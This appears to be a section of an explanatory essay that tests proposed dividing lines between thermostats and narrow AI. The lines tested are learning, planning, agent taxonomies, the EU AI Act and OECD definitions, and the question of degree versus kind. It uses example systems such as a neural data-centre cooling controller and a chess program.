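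Google's system chose its actions differently from the controller of 2025. As Heat Pumping Technologies' *Google puts cooling under AI control* (2018) explains, it read thousands of sensors every five minutes, and its networks predicted the effects of possible actions. It then picked the safe actions with the lowest predicted energy use, which makes it a kind of planner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because it may have been predictive control instead.

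*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real deployments of learned cooling control hasn't kept up with the algorithms. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that a whole building would save as much as one part of it did.

### Six places to draw the line

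To judge a proposed dividing line, we need cases on which most people already agree. The on-off thermostat isn't AI, but the neural cooling controller is. So are a classical chess program, which searches ahead and scores positions by rules its programmers wrote, and a spam filter that uses a neural network that stopped changing when its training ended. People could reasonably disagree about the homeostat, the learning thermostat and the planner, so a line may put these on either side.

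| Proposed line | Systems on the AI side | Systems on the other side | Clear cases it misplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | All but the thermostat, with a low enough threshold | Thermostat | None of these, but it also lets in cars |
| Learning while in use | Homeostat, learning thermostat | Thermostat, planner, neural controller, chess program, spam filter | Neural controller, chess program, spam filter |
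| Having been trained | Learning thermostat, planner, neural controller, spam filter | Thermostat, homeostat, chess program | Chess program |
| Planning | Planner, chess program | Thermostat, homeostat, learning thermostat, neural controller, spam filter | Neural controller, spam filter |
| A goal that people can change without redesigning or retraining the system | Thermostat, learning thermostat, planner, chess program | Homeostat, neural controller, spam filter | Thermostat, neural controller, spam filter |
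| Range of tasks | None | All seven | Neural controller, chess program, spam filter |

Complexity does best in the table, but only because we can set the threshold anywhere. McCarthy pointed out that cars are more complex than thermostats but don't seem to have beliefs. Cars don't seem to be AI either. Many payroll programs are far more complicated than the planner's model of the house, which is one equation.

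Using training as the test for AI misclassifies only the chess program, but it can also classify two identical thermostats differently. Suppose a company trains a model on a million households' dial settings, and the resulting model is "On below 19 °C, off above 21 °C." This is an ordinary thermostat, but it would count as AI under this test, while one with the same thresholds picked by hand would not.

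If AI had to learn while in use, the spam filter would have stopped being AI when its makers froze it. This criterion would also include some planning controllers and exclude others. The one in the table keeps the same house model, but the other version in the Indiana trial updated its model every night, and the controller in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) refits its predictions every hour. Requiring planning would divide the neural cooling controllers, since Google's predicted the effects of possible actions and the 2025 one goes straight from readings to settings.

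Turning a thermostat's dial changes its goal, so a changeable goal is not enough to show intelligence. A stricter test could require that we be able to change how a system ranks outcomes, and not only the number it aims for. The planner would pass, because raising the price it assigns to electricity changes its plans without changing its model of the house. The chess program would also pass, because a programmer could reverse its scores to make it play to lose. The thermostat would fail, as it should, but so would the neural controller, because training has fixed its balance between energy and temperature in its weights.

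A thermostat does one kind of task, as does a narrow AI system by definition, so range of tasks can't distinguish the two. It is more useful for distinguishing both from general AI.

### Learning as the essence of intelligence

Some researchers accept a learning requirement even though it excludes chess programs. Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited computing power, has to respond in time and must be open to problems its designers didn't foresee. A thermostat doesn't adapt, and its rule never requires knowledge it lacks. The homeostat adapts with almost no knowledge, but the only problem it can face is an unstable set of currents. The learning thermostat has to estimate next week's schedule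 from last week's, but it can't be given any other kind of problem.

None of the seven systems fully meets this definition. Wang would probably accept that, because he cared more about whether a definition guides research towards general-purpose systems than whether it fits the usual meaning of "AI".

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. A system is more intelligent if it needs less built-in knowledge and less experience to reach a given level of skill, and if the new tasks differ more from those it has met before. Chollet argued that skill at one task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise it as far as they like with hand-written rules or training data. He also distinguished a program that has a skill from the system that produced the program.

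On this view, the thermostat, the chess program, the spam filter and the neural controller are all products of somebody else's intelligence or a training algorithm's. They differ in how hard their skills were to acquire. The learning thermostat acquires a little skill of its own from a week of dial settings, but its designers had already built in the assumption that people keep regular hours. The homeostat acquires its skill very inefficiently. If only one combination in a thousand is stable, it needs about a thousand tries, and it starts from scratch if an old problem comes back.

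The training method behind the neural controller does better on Chollet's measure because it learned from limited records. But Zhan and colleagues built in a map of which sensors are close to which cooling units, and a symmetry from the laws of physics. The measure would give the method less credit for what it learned with that help. Like universal intelligence, Chollet's measure makes more sense when applied to the training method than to the finished controller.

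### Agent types in textbooks

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* counts anything that senses its environment and acts on it as an agent, and sorts agents by how they choose their actions. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) summarises the five types and gives the thermostat as a standard example of the simplest. The last column applies the types to the systems above.

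| Type | How it chooses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex agent | Applies fixed rules to what it senses now | Thermostat with one threshold, neural cooling controller, spam filter |
| Model-based reflex agent | Also keeps track of something it can't sense now | Thermostat with a dead band, but only just |
| Goal-based agent | Checks whether possible actions would achieve a goal | Chess program that looks only for checkmate |
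| Utility-based agent | Scores the possible outcomes and picks the best action | Planner, chess program that scores positions |
| Learning agent | Improves its own way of choosing | Homeostat, learning thermostat |

The thermostat and the neural controller are in the same row because the types describe how a system chooses its actions while running, not how good its choices are or where its rules came from. A thermostat with a dead band is one row higher because it has one bit of memory.

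In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), Stan Franklin and Art Graesser defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment and that senses and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. They counted a thermostat as an agent, at the very bottom of the scale. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because the payslips it prints normally have no effect on its later input. Every agent in their taxonomy is reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and continuously running. Further properties, such as learning, mobility or communication with other agents, define narrower classes.

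All five controllers are agents by this definition, and two of them are learning agents. The spam filter resembles the payroll program, since moving an email to the junk folder doesn't usually change which emails arrive next. Franklin and Graesser's definition therefore includes the thermostat but excludes the spam filter, which nearly everyone calls AI. The definition works well for its intended purpose of separating agents from other programs, but it can't define narrow AI.

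### Recent papers with a higher threshold

Adlam and colleagues want a more demanding concept of agency than Russell and Norvig's. They mention a biologist who counts even memories as agents, because a traumatic memory can preserve itself despite a person's efforts to suppress it. They don't call such uses wrong, but they are interested in the kind of agency people show when they deliberate. For this, an agent must be able to do three things:

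1. Build a model of the world, including its own place in it.
2. Use the model to work out the likely consequences of different actions.
3. Reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility.

In their example, someone deciding whether to walk to campus weighs the exercise against an 80 percent chance of getting wet. The thermostat makes no such trade-off, but the planner makes a very similar one every hour, between the cost of electricity and the residents' comfort. One might object that the planner doesn't build its own model, since engineers supplied the model's form, though the version that updates its model every night comes closer. If we set aside that objection, a home heating controller with one equation is an agent, while a neural network that cools a data centre may not be.

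Adlam and colleagues also consider a system that looks up the best action for each situation without deliberating. They argue that the table would be impossibly large in a complex environment, so a successful system must represent how results depend on its actions. A server room with 80 readings is too complex for a table, and the neural controller's training included a model of the room. The trained policy may retain much of the information in that model, but it doesn't use the information to compare possible actions.

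Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, sets the threshold higher still. He distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. A Kubernetes operator, his example of execution, is a program that watches a group of computers and applies known corrections when their state differs from the desired one. It is more or less a thermostat for software, and Foster denies that it is an agent because its developers fixed its policy in advance. He also excludes adaptive controllers that only adjust the numbers in a fixed rule, which would rule out the homeostat.

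Foster describes a continuum that runs from fixed procedures through adjustable policies and planners to open-ended policy generators. He counts only the last as agents, because they can take a goal in ordinary language and work out what to do with unfamiliar tools, without engineers having listed the possible actions and their effects. The planner generates its own plans, but only within a model that engineers gave it. All five controllers and the chess program therefore do not qualify, and Foster's definition separates today's language-model agents from most narrow AI.

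*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* gives a related reason for looking beyond feedback. Feedback explains how a system approaches a target, but not how it decides which of several targets matters now or whether to act at all. The paper describes a hypothetical personal assistant that receives an urgent warning from work, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. It has to decide what to raise, what to postpone and when to keep quiet. A thermostat never has this problem because it has only one target and one way to pursue it. The neural controller has to balance energy against temperature, but its designers decided how much each one matters.

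### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act applies only to AI systems. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A thermostat also generates an output from its input, so whether it counts as an AI system depends largely on what "infers" means. One commentary reviewed in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) calls inference the only characteristic that distinguishes AI systems from classical software.

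The European Commission published draft guidelines on the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system on 6 February 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025). It adopted the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) that July. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

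In the guidelines, inference includes what happens while developers are building a system. A network that learned its rule from data counts as AI even if the rule never changes afterwards, because adapting after deployment is optional. Systems can also qualify by drawing conclusions from knowledge that experts have encoded. Systems whose rules people alone have written do not qualify. The European Commission also excludes several kinds of system that can infer only in a narrow way:

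- *Aids to mathematical optimisation*, including physics-based models in which machine learning only estimates some of the parameters.
- *Basic data processing*, such as sorting a database by fixed instructions.
- *Classical heuristics*, meaning ready-made rules of thumb or trial and error without learning from data.
- *Simple prediction*, such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's.

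The on-off thermostat is clearly outside the Act. The homeostat is probably outside it too because it works by trial and error, although it determines from its input how to generate its outputs, which fits the wording of Article 3(1) surprisingly well. The learning thermostat is outside if it only averages past dial settings, but could be inside if it uses a more sophisticated model. The neural controller is inside because the guidelines list reinforcement learning among the techniques that enable inference.

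The planner is the hardest to classify. It estimates the heat resistance of a house and puts the estimate into a physical equation, much like the use of machine learning in physics-based models that the guidelines exclude. But that exclusion is for systems that make calculations more efficient, and the planner makes decisions about a house. It also uses a trained program to predict heat gains from the weather, and the guidelines list predicting energy consumption from weather forecasts and other data as an example of what AI systems do.

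The Irish Council for Civil Liberties made a similar criticism of the guidelines in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*. It argues that logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is outside the definition when it speeds up an optimisation but inside it when it helps decide who receives public benefits. If so, whether a system is AI depends partly on its purpose, and nobody could classify the planner from its code alone.

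The guidelines also give a chess program that uses minimax, the classical method of searching ahead, as an example of an excluded heuristic. This seems to conflict with their list of qualifying logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which includes "search and optimisation methods". The exclusion also means Deep Blue, perhaps the most famous narrow AI system of the twentieth century, would probably not be AI under the Act.

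The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a very similar definition, which its member countries revised in November 2023. Its explanatory memorandum, published the following March (OECD, 2024), also applies "infers" to both building and using a system, and covers both machine learning and knowledge-based approaches. But it has no list of exclusions like the Commission's, and leaves anyone who needs a narrower definition to add further conditions.

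| System | AI Act, under the guidelines | OECD definition |
|---|---|---|
| On-off thermostat | No | Probably not, since an engineer worked out the rule |
| Homeostat | Probably not | Arguably yes |
| Learning thermostat | Depends on how it learns | Yes |
| Planner | Unclear | Yes |
| Neural controller | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program | No | Probably yes |
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes |

The uncertain cases may matter little in practice, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. A regulator mainly needs its definition to cover the systems that could do harm, and it can leave the status of home heating systems unclear.

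### A difference of degree or of kind?

The best argument for a difference of degree is that an ordinary thermostat already is a neural network, though a very small one. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and switches on if the total is positive. Let T be the temperature, and let b be 1 if the heater was on a moment ago and 0 if it was off. A neuron that switches the heater on when

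19 + 2b − T > 0

is a thermostat with a dead band. If the heater is off, it comes on below 19 °C, and if it is on, it stays on until the room reaches 21 °C. We could add inputs for the time of day and the weather, then more neurons, then more rooms, until we had a network as large as the one that cools the data centre. Each addition might make the controller slightly better, but none would look like the moment when it became AI. Training doesn't provide such a moment either, because an engineer with enough patience could have typed in the same weights.

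Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, says that agency comes in degrees, with a thermostat near the bottom, then a chess engine that plans many moves ahead, then a human being who chooses goals and pursues them for years. Levine asks what increases along this scale and, for now, suggests measuring the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete about half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would take. On software tasks, this length had risen to about sixteen hours by May 2026. The measure is useful for comparing language models, but it can't place a thermostat on the scale, because a thermostat can't do any of the tasks.

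The best argument for a difference of kind comes from a controller even simpler than the neural network. It stores two predictions, that heating will warm the room by one degree and that not heating will cool it by one degree. It always chooses the action whose predicted result is closer to 20 °C. At 19.5 °C, for example, heating would lead to 20.5 °C and not heating to 18.5 °C, so it heats. It switches at exactly 20 °C, like a thermostat with a single threshold, and is hardly more complicated.

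Suppose somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, a case Levine also uses. To correct the thermostat, someone has to work out the right behaviour and reverse the switch. The tiny planner can compute the right behaviour itself once someone swaps its two predictions, because it contains information about what its actions do. The thermostat contains only instructions, and adding more thresholds gives it more instructions but nothing that could be true or false about the heater.

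Levine adds that an agent that kept succeeding after such changes would need a model of the world. The theorem he has in mind is about agents that are aware of each change and respond well to it straight away. It does not cover the homeostat, which recovers from a reversed connection without a model, but only after failing repeatedly.

Both arguments seem right but incomplete. Storing instructions differs in kind from working out actions from their consequences, but this difference doesn't separate thermostats from narrow AI. The neural controller and the spam filter also store instructions, though unlike the thermostat, they learned them from data.

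We could therefore say that a narrow AI system either learns or plans, where learning includes training before use. This definition classifies all four clear cases correctly and is close to the AI Act's two groups of techniques, before the Commission's exclusions. But it also counts the trained thermostat with thresholds at 19 and 21 °C, and the tiny planner with two predictions, as narrow AI. To exclude them, we have to require that the learning or planning achieve something a simple rule couldn't. The Commission does this for learning when it excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. How much more a system has to achieve is a matter of degree.
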